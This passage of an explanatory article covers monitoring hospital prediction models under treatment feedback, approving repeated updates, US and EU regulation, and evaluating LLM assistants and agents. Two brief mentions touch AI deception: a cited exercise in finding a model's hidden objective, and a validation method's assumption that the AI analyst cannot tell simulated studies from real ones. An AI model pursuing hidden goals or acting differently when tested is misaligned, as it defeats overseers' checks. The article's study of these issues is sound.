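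Whether a higher AUROC is a good sign depends on how doctors treated patients before they used the model. In the radiotherapy example, doctors had treated everyone, and the AUROC rose because patients who lost treatment did worse. If nobody received the preventive drug before the hospital introduced its alert, a useful alert would lower the AUROC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove such rules for a model with a single yes-or-no feature, when doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. They recommend the rules only for reviewing models that hospitals have already adopted without a proper evaluation.

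They also prove that if such a model is well calibrated both before and after release, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either doctors treat patients as before, or they have changed treatment only where it has no effect. The result is less strict for models with more features, because gains for some patients could cancel out losses for others with the same predicted risk. Even so, a hospital that requires an alert to stay perfectly calibrated may be requiring one that doesn't prevent any of the outcomes it predicts.

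### Outcomes known only for the cases someone checked

A bank must grant a loan to learn whether the applicant will repay it. Outcome data like this are called selective labels, because a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. In medicine the problem is known as verification bias. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) traces it to work from 1983 on diagnostic tests whose results influence who gets a biopsy.

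Suppose the hospital runs its confirming test on all 149 flagged patients but on only one in ten of the others. Without the drug, it would find 56 cases among the flagged patients and, on average, 1.4 of the 14 among the rest. Apparent sensitivity would be 56/57.4, or 98%. If the hospital chose which unflagged patients to test at random, it could count each case found among them as ten and recover the true 80%. If doctors chose the patients who looked most ill, multiplying by ten would overstate the number of missed cases.

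Treatment and selective testing can also hide each other's effects. With the drug, the hospital would record 28 flagged cases and 1.4 unflagged ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 95%. There would be no sign in that figure that the drug had halved the number of true alerts in the records.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo and colleagues coined the term performative prediction in 2020 for predictions that influence their own targets. Ordinary training assumes a fixed source of data. Here the data depend on the model in use, so let $D(\theta)$ be the distribution that arises when people act on a network with weights $\theta$. The performative risk is the network's average loss on the data it helps to produce:

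$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(f_\theta(X), Y)\big]$$

Retraining on $D(\theta)$ gives new weights, which change the data again. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this cycle converges. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues explain why a hospital might not want it to converge. For example, a patient's risk might be 50% without treatment and 10% with it. A score of 30% can be stable if it prompts milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient gets less treatment than a 50% risk would justify.

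Low performative risk is the wrong aim for many systems, because their predictions are meant to trigger an action that prevents the predicted outcome. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) gives patient monitoring in intensive care as an example.

### Simulations of monitoring under feedback

One way to avoid the effect of treatment is to monitor only untreated patients. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, worked out when this is valid. Untreated patients are mostly low-risk, so their overall error rate or AUROC is an unreliable estimate of the figure for all patients. But monitors can compare patients at the same predicted risk if doctors' treatment decisions depend only on the prediction and other recorded facts. If doctors also rely on something unrecorded, such as how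 ill a patient looks, the method can still detect a change in performance as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

Detection can take longer when doctors rely heavily on the model. The researchers simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and almost nobody below it. When the true risks changed most among high-risk patients, alarms came much later because hardly any of those patients remained untreated. The invented hospital is an extreme case. Every flagged patient there gets the drug, so the method would provide no information about them.

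In another simulation, doctors began to give more weight to unrecorded information just as the true risks changed, and the power to detect the change fell by 30%. The researchers thought the two shifts were unlikely to coincide. Doctors who notice a model's errors might well give more weight to unrecorded information, though probably somewhat later.

Feng and colleagues (2023) simulated a model that predicts readmission to hospital within 30 days. After each prediction, a doctor decides whether to schedule an early follow-up appointment. They compared a naive monitor with six that correct for the doctors' decisions, in 12 scenarios where the true risks changed suddenly after 500 patients. The naive monitor was the fastest to raise an alarm when risks changed for everyone, but partly because apparent positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other scenarios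 it was among the slowest.

The best corrected monitors checked for predictions that were too extreme in any group of patients, instead of tracking average predictive values. Assigning follow-up partly at random sped up detection when the change affected outcomes with follow-up, and slowed it when the change affected outcomes without follow-up. Randomising made little difference to the best monitors, which suggests that a hospital could sometimes avoid it. But the simulated doctors used only recorded facts about their patients, and a hospital cannot verify that its own doctors do the same.

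### Withholding some alerts at random

If chance decides which alerts staff see, the hospital no longer has to guess how doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose it withholds 10% of alerts for four weeks. The network still computes every risk, but for about 60 of the 596 flagged patients no alert appears, and they get ordinary care. If 38% of them develop the condition, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.38 \times 0.62}{60}} \approx 0.12$$

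The true figure could plausibly be between 26% and 50%. That range excludes the 19% in the ordinary records, so the hospital would know that treatment explains at least part of the gap. But the hospital could not tell whether the positive predictive value had fallen from 38% to 32%. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many patients.

Comparing these 60 patients with the other 536 also shows how much the alert helps. The difference would be about 19 percentage points, give or take 13. The drawback is that roughly 22 of the 60 would develop the condition instead of 11.

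The hospital cannot avoid withholding scores by studying flagged patients whom doctors left untreated, because doctors may have judged those patients healthier. Nurses may also learn which blood results usually trigger an alert and treat patients whose scores are withheld anyway. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate staff to patients with and without scores, where that is ethically acceptable.

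They also calculated how many patients to hold out for retraining a model. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. With 80,000 pregnancies a year and a new model every five years, one method gave a best holdout size of 10,271 out of 400,000, or about 2.6%, and another gave 13,313. The expected number of cases was almost the same, at 8,172 and 8,164. The learning curve came from synthetic data, and the paper's text and formula are inconsistent about whether aspirin prevents 37% or 63% of cases, so the general approach is more useful than the specific numbers. Under the paper's assumptions, a population four times as large needs a holdout group only about twice as large, so larger populations can hold out a smaller share of patients.

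### Remedies that do not withhold individual alerts

A team can instead model the effect of treatment. If a trial has shown that the drug prevents half of cases, the team can double the 28 cases among flagged patients to estimate that 56 would have occurred without treatment. If the drug really prevents only 40%, the correct figure is 47, and doubling overstates positive predictive value by six percentage points. More elaborate models estimate each patient's risk with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues note that these models ideally need data from randomised trials, and that without such data the team has to assume that the records contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

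The hospital could also switch the alert off for everyone. At about 21 alerts a day, it would have 60 untreated flagged patients in three days. The number of additional cases per patient would be the same as with random withholding, but the hospital would have no comparison group from those days, and an unusual weekend could distort the result. Patients also went untreated during the silent trial before release, so its labels are free of the alert's influence. Collecting those labels didn't take the alert away from any patient, but they become less relevant as patients and care change.

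Alternatively, the hospital can judge the whole policy of alerts and treatment mainly by what happens to patients rather than by accuracy. For the invented alert, having 42 cases a week instead of 70 matters more than any apparent fall in sensitivity. Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020), in *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, found that evaluations without data from an actual intervention estimate nothing meaningful, need strong assumptions or give only a best-case limit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore prefer trials that randomise which caregivers have access to the model.

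If cases rise again, patient outcomes alone are not enough to identify the cause. The network may be missing patients, the drug may be working less well, or nurses may have stopped responding. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often staff follow a model's advice. If the model's accuracy seems to fall, successful treatment is a plausible explanation when staff nearly always follow the advice, but not when they rarely do.

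### When withholding an alert is acceptable

The ethical objection to withholding alerts is that the hospital knowingly leaves some patients without help it could give them, mainly for the benefit of later patients. Researchers who run trials generally accept random assignment when experts are unsure which option is better, a condition called equipoise. Ethics committees also expect that everyone gets at least standard care, that the study is no larger than necessary, and that someone independent can stop it. Patients normally have to consent, though a committee may waive this when the risk is minimal.

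A new alert can easily meet the condition of equipoise, but one that has just halved the number of cases in a trial cannot, although doubt may return after years of changes in patients and treatment. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that refusing to withhold scores can itself be unethical, because everyone then depends on a model that nobody can update properly. This is a strong argument about total harm, but it does not address the objection of a patient harmed because an alert was withheld. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings withholding a score from even one patient is unacceptable. They consider withholding easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, which are not life-threatening and are usually found by ordinary care.

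Eleven additional cases of a dangerous condition in four weeks would be hard to defend. The hospital could limit the harm by withholding alerts only from patients just above the threshold. Among 60 patients with a risk of 12%, the drug prevents about four cases instead of 11. The results would show whether the alert is still accurate for those patients, but not for patients to whom it assigns a risk of 50%.

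## Acting on results: who decides, when to stop and how to approve an update

If monitoring shows that the hospital alert has got worse, somebody has to decide whether to keep it running, switch it off or change it. Only the hospital knows what happened to its patients, but usually only the developer can inspect or retrain the network.

Most hospitals depend on outside developers in this way. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of US hospitals used some form of AI in 2025. Of these, 88% had tools from third-party developers and 75% had tools from their records-system supplier. About half said they had developed some themselves, but many of those tools are probably adapted commercial models.

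### Who should monitor, and what gets in the way

For NIST's report on monitoring, Rao and colleagues drew on workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds. For the invented alert, these might look like this:

| Kind of monitoring | Example | Who can most easily check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the alert still find 80% of cases? | Hospital |
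| Operational | Do scores arrive within ten minutes? | Hospital and supplier |
| Human factors | Do nurses respond to alerts? | Hospital |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the scores? | Supplier and the hospital's IT staff |
| Compliance | Does the hospital use the alert as the law and the supplier's terms allow? | Hospital and supplier |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off across all hospitals that use it? | Nobody alone |

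Rao and colleagues list who should do the monitoring as an open question. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the 87 papers the team reviewed, which may mean that researchers have neglected the topic.

Sharing information would help, but a developer does not know how customers use its model unless they monitor that use and report what they find. Customers may also have personal data in their logs that they cannot legally share without consent. Customers lack information too. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

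Workshop participants also complained that there were no accepted standards for what to monitor or how. Several organisations run databases of AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and one participant thought that incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage. News coverage is unlikely to pick up small declines in performance, such as an alert missing a few more patients a week than it used to.

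A supplier has little reason to build monitoring tools if customers will not pay extra for them, and a company that publishes its own failures may help its competitors. Monitoring also requires staff who understand the system. These are the views of people who chose to attend, and Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each problem is.

### How many US hospitals monitor their models

One prominent survey figure on how many hospitals monitor AI is easy to misread. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) states that only 58.1% of hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after implementation in 2024, and that most of these lacked continuous drift detection. It cites *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which uses an American Hospital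 Association survey. In that paper, the 58.1% covers only hospitals that had adopted machine learning, and the results on evaluation include no figure for drift detection.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the same survey in more detail. Of the hospitals that used predictive AI, 58% evaluated or monitored all or most of their models after implementation, and about 20% did so for some or a few. In total, 79% monitored at least some. Huang and colleagues' figures for checks of accuracy and bias, 70.7% and 56.9%, also match those of Chang and colleagues for all or most models. The 58.1% is therefore almost certainly the share of AI-using hospitals that monitored all or most of their models.

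Another 18% did not know whether they monitored their models, which leaves about 3% that reported no monitoring. The 18% is worrying because the association had asked for the survey to go to whoever knew most about the hospital's information technology.

Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found a lower figure in the same survey, with 53.3% of hospitals monitoring most or all of their models. Much of the difference is probably because they counted 1,752 hospitals, including some whose models were not connected to the records system, while Chang and colleagues counted 1,587. About a third of the 1,752 hospitals neither checked most of their models for accuracy or bias nor monitored most of them after release.

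All these figures may be too favourable. Hospitals reported on themselves, and only about half of those invited responded. The researchers gave more weight to the types of hospital that responded less often, but this does not help if, within each type, hospitals with good monitoring were more likely to respond. The question also combined evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that checked a model once after installing it may have given the same answer as one that checks every week.

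### Deciding in advance when to switch a system off

Monitoring is of little use if nobody knows what to do about a bad result. One participant in the NIST workshops found it unclear what the plan was when someone detected an anomaly. Others wanted teams to set thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction. For the hospital alert, a plan might include these:

| What the team finds | What it does |
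|---|---|
| More than 1% of scores arrive late on one day | Nurses use the paper checklist until IT staff repair the connection |
| A statistical alarm for falling sensitivity | The team investigates within a week, and the alert stays on |
| The alert finds fewer cases than the checklist would | The hospital switches the alert off |
| One alert appears at the wrong patient's bedside | The hospital switches the alert off immediately |

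The team should set these thresholds before release, because it may later be tempted to excuse a system everyone is used to. The thresholds must also allow for ordinary variation. Conteh and colleagues describe a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between periods. A fixed limit of 0.68 would have required the hospitals to switch the tool off in at least one period, even if nothing lasting had changed.

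Whether to switch off a system that has got worse depends on what would replace it. Suppose the alert's sensitivity falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so that it misses 30% of cases, more than the 25% that the hospital's claim allows. It still finds 49 of the week's 70 cases. If the checklist finds 60% of cases, it would find only 42, so switching the alert off would mean missing seven more patients a week. The hospital would do better to keep the alert on while looking for the cause, unless false alerts take up too much of the nurses' time. It should also check whether sensitivity only appears to have fallen because staff are treating flagged patients successfully.

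Somebody must have the authority to switch the alert off at any hour. Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals made more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter named four. They compare this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. Several checks can catch more errors, but they can also delay an urgent decision if the groups wait for each other. A hospital can keep its committees and still name one person per shift who may switch the alert off without asking them. It could require a committee's approval to switch it back on.

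The fallback needs maintenance too. If nurses have not filled in the checklist for two years, some will not know how, and the ward may no longer have enough staff to do it. The hospital could practise using the checklist for a day every few months. Returning to an earlier version of the network is quicker, but it helps only if an update caused the problem. If the laboratory has changed its equipment, the old version may fail as well.

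The hospital can switch off the alerts but leave the network running. The team can then find the fault and test a repair using predictions and outcomes that the alerts have not influenced. An incident report should record the software version, the inputs, the score, what staff did and what happened to the patient. Without the version and the inputs, the developer may be unable to reproduce the failure. The report should also go to other hospitals that use the same version, since they may have the same fault without knowing it.

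### Why a repair reopens validation

In ordinary software, a programmer can often fix one faulty rule without changing the others. Retraining a network can change all its weights, so it may alter predictions unrelated to the fault. Engineers call it a regression when a new version fails at something the old one did correctly.

Even a large improvement in the average score can hide regressions. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92%. Let $b$ be the share of all cases that go from wrong to right and $a$ the share that go from right to wrong. Then

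$$b - a = 2\%, \qquad b \le 10\% \quad\Rightarrow\quad a \le 8\%$$

because the old version was wrong on only 10% of cases. In the worst case, the update corrects all the old errors and introduces new ones in 8% of cases. If the two versions' errors were independent, $a$ would be 0.90 × 0.08, or 7.2%, which is almost as bad.

These new errors could all affect one group. Suppose that 10 of every 100 patients are over 80, and that the old version is right for nine of them and for 81 of the 90 younger patients. The new version might be right for all 90 younger patients but only two of the older ones. Overall accuracy would rise from 90% to 92%, but accuracy for patients over 80 would fall from 90% to 20%.

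Teams can look for regressions by running both versions on the same labelled cases and examining every case where the answer changed. Even if the hospital alert's detected cases rise from 56 to 58 a week, the new version could miss up to 12 patients whom the old one would have caught. Doctors should review some of those cases before release to judge how much harm the new misses would do. Nurses also learn from experience when to doubt the alert, and an update can make that experience misleading.

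Replacing a single component can do as much damage as retraining. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) cites an AI agent that tests hypotheses, with a target false positive rate of at most 10%. When researchers replaced its language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, with Claude Haiku 3.5, its false positive rate rose from 8.2% to 78% on one benchmark.

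Even a repair aimed at one known fault has to be checked in use. In 2025, Waymo's robotaxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. After Waymo updated its software, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more violations that November. Waymo filed a recall of the software in December. The district had cameras on its buses, so it didn't need the company's records to see that the problem continued.

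A few weeks without a violation would have been weak evidence that the repair had worked. To support a claim that the cars pass fewer than one stopped bus in 500, Waymo would need about 1,500 encounters without a violation. It would also have to rerun its other tests, since a car that is more cautious around buses might brake unnecessarily for other large yellow vehicles.

### Approving one update after another

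When a team updates its system often, wrong approvals accumulate over repeated tests, as false alarms do in weekly monitoring. If 20 unacceptable updates each have a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one is approved.

The problem is worse if the team reuses the same test set. Developers see which versions pass and adjust the next one accordingly, so they gradually fit the system to those particular cases. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of an update that passes the test perfectly by copying the correct decision for every stored test case, but gets everything else wrong.

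Continual validation is a proposed method for AI analysts, which are programs that use language models to analyse data and draw conclusions. In one of two examples, the analyst decides whether a new version of a drug delivers the same amount of active substance to the body as the original. In the other, it decides whether a shop's new app feature increases purchases. The method limits the false positive rate, which is how often the analyst declares the drugs equivalent when they are not, or recommends a feature that does not increase purchases.

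Each update goes through the following steps:

1. The team freezes the new version, so that nobody can adjust it to the test.
2. A program simulates new datasets in which a positive conclusion would be wrong. One scenario for the drug analyst has 36 volunteers, 10% of whom drop out, and a drug exactly at the legal limit of difference.
3. The new version analyses these datasets, and the program calculates an upper confidence limit on its false positive rate in each scenario.
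4. The team releases the version only if this limit is at most 4.52% in every scenario. This is slightly below the overall target of 5%, to allow for the small chance that a bad version gets through.

The test also becomes stricter with each update. For update number $r$, the permitted chance of wrongly approving it is

$$\delta_r = \frac{6}{\pi^2 r^2} \times 0.4\%$$

This is about 0.24% for the first update, 0.06% for the second and 0.0024% for the tenth. These chances add up to at most 0.4%, however many updates follow. Sun and colleagues reserve another 0.1% for errors in the standard analysis they compare each update with. The chance of ever releasing a version above 4.52% in the tested scenarios is therefore at most 0.5%.

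To try the method, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 propose ten updates in a row, and repeated this 20 times for each of five release rules. They then used separate simulations to estimate the true false positive rate of every released version. The table shows the share of runs that released at least one version above 5%:

| Release rule | Drug studies | App features |
|---|---|---|
| Release every update | 100% | 60% |
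| Release if the update detects more real effects | 100% | 95% |
| Test every update on the same benchmark | 20% | 0% |
| Choose only among options tested at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Continual validation | 0% | 0% |

Without validation, false positive rates reached 9.8% for drugs and 18.3% for app features. Releasing whichever version detected more real effects was worse for app features, where the rate reached 81.7%, because an analyst can detect more real effects by reporting an effect more often.

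A test that rejected every update would also have a perfect safety record, so Sun and colleagues compared how often the final versions detected real effects with the result for an ideal developer who could estimate every version's error rates accurately. Continual validation achieved 82% of the ideal for drugs and 96% for app features. Choosing among options fixed at the start achieved only 52% and 80%, because it excluded rules that the language model generated later. In one run, continual validation rejected a proposal to check the app data daily, which would have raised the false positive rate to 17%. The language model then proposed a rule that allowed an early decision only when the evidence was very strong.

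Continual validation did not always outperform a fixed benchmark. The benchmark failed for drugs because it lacked the scenarios in which the harmful updates did badly. For app features, it contained all the relevant scenarios. Using it there led to no bad releases and achieved 98% of the ideal, slightly more than continual validation. Reusing a benchmark is risky, but it does not always cause harm within ten updates.

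Continual validation had no failures in 20 runs, but that alone supports only a failure rate below about 14%, so the mathematical proof is the stronger evidence. The proof covers only scenarios that the team simulates, and it assumes that the analyst cannot tell simulated studies from real ones. In 690 scenarios outside the test, the released versions had rates at or below 5% in at least 666, and the highest rate was 5.8%. The exceptions all involved volunteers who dropped out for reasons related to their results.

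A hospital would find the method harder to use, because nobody can simulate patients as reliably as drug measurements. It would have to test each update on real patients whom no earlier test had included. Suppose it allows a total risk of 5%, divided among updates in the same way, and wants an 80% chance of approving a version whose true sensitivity is 0.80 when the minimum is 0.75. Testing the first update would take about 530 true cases, or seven and a half weeks of patients, and testing the tenth would take about 1,330, or 19 weeks. A hospital that updates its alert every month could not collect cases fast enough.

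A team must also choose what to compare each update with. If it accepts any version whose sensitivity is at most 0.02 below the previous one's, five updates could each pass and still lower the alert's sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Sun and colleagues avoid it by comparing every version with one fixed reference.

### What regulators require

A manufacturer that significantly changes a medical device in the United States normally has to apply to the FDA again. For AI devices, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one and what harm each could do. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

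This gives manufacturers a reason to decide on their tests before they have an update to defend. But a plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and fixing an unexpected fault may still require a new application. The tests in a plan can also become less reliable if the manufacturer reuses the same data for every update. Sun and colleagues suggest that continual validation could provide a statistical framework for such plans, though they have not tried it on a medical device.

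US rules on monitoring are less settled. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including what should trigger a closer look. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Neither document requires anyone to monitor a device. Conteh and colleagues point out that several federal agencies each oversee part of hospital AI, but none coordinates the oversight.

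The FDA has begun to pay for some monitoring itself. In December 2026, ECRI (2026), a non-profit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to track how AI devices perform in US hospitals. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish the results on a website and test some devices in its own laboratory. It is recruiting hospitals until March 2027. If the 12 months begin after that, the full analysis cannot appear before spring 2028.

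Pooling data in this way could especially help small hospitals. A hospital with seven true cases a week would need nearly 16 weeks to collect the 109 cases needed to detect a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.70. Ten such hospitals together would need less than two weeks. But a fall at only one of them would barely change the pooled figure, so ECRI would also have to look at each hospital separately. Hospitals that volunteer may also have better staff and records than the rest. The announcement does not include the number of hospitals or devices.

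The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, and to report serious incidents. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and warn the supplier of risks. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In the meantime, makers of medical devices have surveillance duties under the EU's separate device regulation.

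### Approving sooner in exchange for monitoring

Regulators could approve systems on less evidence if developers and users had to monitor them afterwards. Tests before release cannot realistically find very rare failures or predict how a hospital will change, and few devices have been through trials that measure patient outcomes. Delaying approval also leaves patients without a system that may help them.

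Suppose the hospital is 80% sure that its alert prevents 28 cases a week, but sees a 20% chance that it causes 30 additional cases, because nurses pay less attention to patients without an alert. Another 26 weeks of tests would mean forgoing, on average,

$$0.80 \times 28 \times 26 \approx 582$$

prevented cases. Releasing the alert now would cause an average of 0.20 × 30 = 6 additional cases a week until somebody discovered the harm. If monitoring revealed it within ten weeks, the expected cost would be 60 cases, and early release would be much the better choice. If nobody monitored the alert, the expected harm would exceed the 582 cases after 97 weeks.

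The example assumes that 26 more weeks of tests would reveal the harm and that monitoring could too. Ordinary accuracy figures might not reveal it, because the additional cases would look like patients the network had failed to flag. The hospital would need a comparison with patients cared for without the alert, and the agreement has to include that comparison from the start.

Critics can reasonably object that the monitoring may never happen. A developer has a strong reason to finish a trial it needs for approval, but much less reason to look for faults in a product it is already selling. In the American survey, a third of hospitals that used predictive models did not evaluate or monitor most of them. Larger hospitals and those in a hospital system were more likely to report checking accuracy and bias on their own patients. A small independent hospital may have nobody who can run these checks.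 One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal monitoring when so many fail to comply with existing rules.

Conteh and colleagues propose a national registry of hospital AI, compulsory oversight committees in hospitals, and performance guarantees from developers. These measures would make duties clearer, but the committees would add costs for hospitals that already struggle to pay for monitoring. A regulator could instead make approval expire after two years unless the developer submitted results from an agreed number of patients. It could also require the developer to fund the data collection before the first sale. A developer that failed to monitor would then lose sales, and the regulator could act without first proving that patients had been harmed.

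## Validating general-purpose models and agents

The invented alert computes one number from blood results, so the hospital can state where it should work and compare each prediction with what happened to the patient. Suppose the hospital also buys an assistant built on a large language model, a deep network trained on vast amounts of text. Staff ask it about drugs and have it draft discharge letters. It can also act as an agent, using software tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as looking up a patient's record and booking a scan.

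### What changes when a system accepts any text

A hospital's general-purpose assistant has no fixed operating domain, because the hospital cannot list in advance what people will type. The hospital can forbid some uses, but staff may ignore the ban. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, point out that misuse can make a system look unsafe, so an auditor first has to decide which uses are reasonable. The error rate also depends on the mix of uses. Suppose the assistant only writes letters and answers drug questions, and gets 1% of the letters and 10% of the answers wrong. Its overall error rate is 1.9% when drug questions are a tenth of its work and 5.5% when they are half.

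Free-text answers are harder to score than yes-or-no predictions. Two good discharge letters may share few phrases, and a letter almost identical to a good one could be dangerous if it changes a dose from 5 milligrams to 50. Automatic measures of textual similarity can miss such errors. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) cites a case in which software documentation scored well on similarity despite factual errors.

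The same question can also get different answers, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. If the assistant gets a question wrong on one attempt in ten, a tester who asks once has a 90% chance of missing the fault. The tester would have to ask 22 times to have a 90% chance of seeing it. Testers therefore have to repeat questions as well as vary them.

The supplier may change the model while the hospital is still testing it. OpenAI added test results for two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to its safety documents on 22 September 2026. By 7 October it had published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a safety report on an update to both. A hospital that needs seven weeks to test one version could not keep up with updates two weeks apart. It could ask for a contract that keeps the old version available until it has tested the new one.

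Even if the supplier never changes the model, the hospital has to test it as part of the assembled assistant, with the instructions, records and booking software that staff will use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, and that results in one format do not predict the size of the difference. A model that avoids harmful answers in a multiple-choice test may do worse when it writes freely or uses tools.

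### How errors accumulate over a long task

An agent that usually succeeds at each step can still fail at most long tasks. If it completes each task with probability 0.90, and failures are independent, its chance of completing ten in a row is

$$0.90^{10} \approx 0.35$$

To complete all ten 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% on each.

Failures are often correlated, which can raise an agent's chance of completing a series of tasks. Suppose an agent fails at all ten tasks for one patient in ten, whose record is in an old format, and never fails for the others. Its success rate per task is 90%, and it completes all ten tasks for 90% of patients, compared with about 35% if failures were independent. The agent may also notice some of its errors. If failures are independent but it finds and repairs half of them, its success rate per task rises to 95% and its chance of completing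 all ten to about 60%. A team therefore has to test the whole series, since it cannot calculate the success rate for the series from the average for single tasks.

The research organisation METR measures how long a task can be before an AI agent becomes unreliable, based on the time a skilled person would need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) tracks both. The 50% horizon was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

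A hospital would not accept an agent that fails half the time. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, the 80% horizon would be

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 0.80}{\ln 0.50} \approx 3.9 \text{ hours}$$

and the 99% horizon about ten minutes. These are calculations, not METR's measurements. The measured 80% horizon can be much shorter if the model always fails at some tasks that take a person only an hour. Later models have longer horizons, but METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

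### Why benchmark scores can mislead

Developers usually compare language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between models' results before release and their performance in the real world. It concludes that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict that performance, and that tests before release cannot anticipate every kind of failure. The experiment by Bean and colleagues, in which people did much worse with chatbots than the chatbots did alone, is evidence of this gap. A study cited in the report is weaker evidence. It examined more than 300,000 real medical interactions and found unsafe or ambiguous responses from models with strong benchmark scores, but it would need to show how often these occurred, because almost any system would produce some bad responses in that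 many interactions.

Mondal and Bhardwaj collected 28 cases in education, health care, software and law where a good score did not lead to a good result. They distinguish three types of failure:

- In "proxy displacement", developers measure something convenient in place of what matters. One American algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care as a stand-in for their medical need. At the same risk score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients.
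- In "temporal collapse", evaluators measure how well people do while they have the system and ignore what happens later. Students may finish more assignments with a chatbot but learn less.
- In "distributional concealment", a good average hides poor results for some people or places.

These types are useful for planning tests, but the 28 cases are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Mondal and Bhardwaj do not explain how they chose the cases, and their table includes only those in which results diverged from benchmarks. The table would look the same whether this happened with 28 of 30 systems or 28 of 3,000. The paper also gives the number of cases as 28, 25 and 24 in different places, and its main figure assigns only 20 cases to a type.

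The paper is about generative AI, but several of its cases are not, including the Epic sepsis model, intensive-care monitor alarms, and a system for scoring prison sentencing risks. Others are possible failures rather than observed ones. For example, the paper infers from older research on memory that AI-written summaries could plausibly harm learning. The paper is also inconsistent about Epic. Its text reports that the model performed poorly in Michigan, but its table describes those results as "high or reasonable".

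A benchmark can also contain faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems that uses automatic tests to check a model's code. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, or 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, or about one in six problems in the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Faulty tests lower a model's score and leaked problems raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone which effect was larger.

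Even working code may not lead to much software that people use. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. The 180% is a maximum, so the typical gap may be smaller. People still have to review code, test it and decide what to release, and these steps may not have become faster, so the gap does not show that the models' code was bad. A company that wants more finished products should therefore count releases in its own trial.

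### Whether better tests are closing the gap

Defenders of benchmarks reply that these are faults of particular tests, and that developers can write harder ones, keep them secret and replace them often. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain why this gets more expensive. A task distinguishes between two models only if one solves it and the other does not. As models improve, they all solve the easy tasks, and only scarce experts can write hard enough replacements. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping tasks secret but publishing the procedures for writing and scoring them. Their argument is mainly theoretical, so it gives little indication of how quickly any benchmark will stop distinguishing between models.

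Mondal and Bhardwaj accept that better benchmarks help, but object that making a test harder does not ensure that it measures the right thing. A test of how well a model predicts the cost of care, for example, does not measure how well it predicts medical need, however hard the test is. A one-time test also cannot show whether people lose skills over a year.

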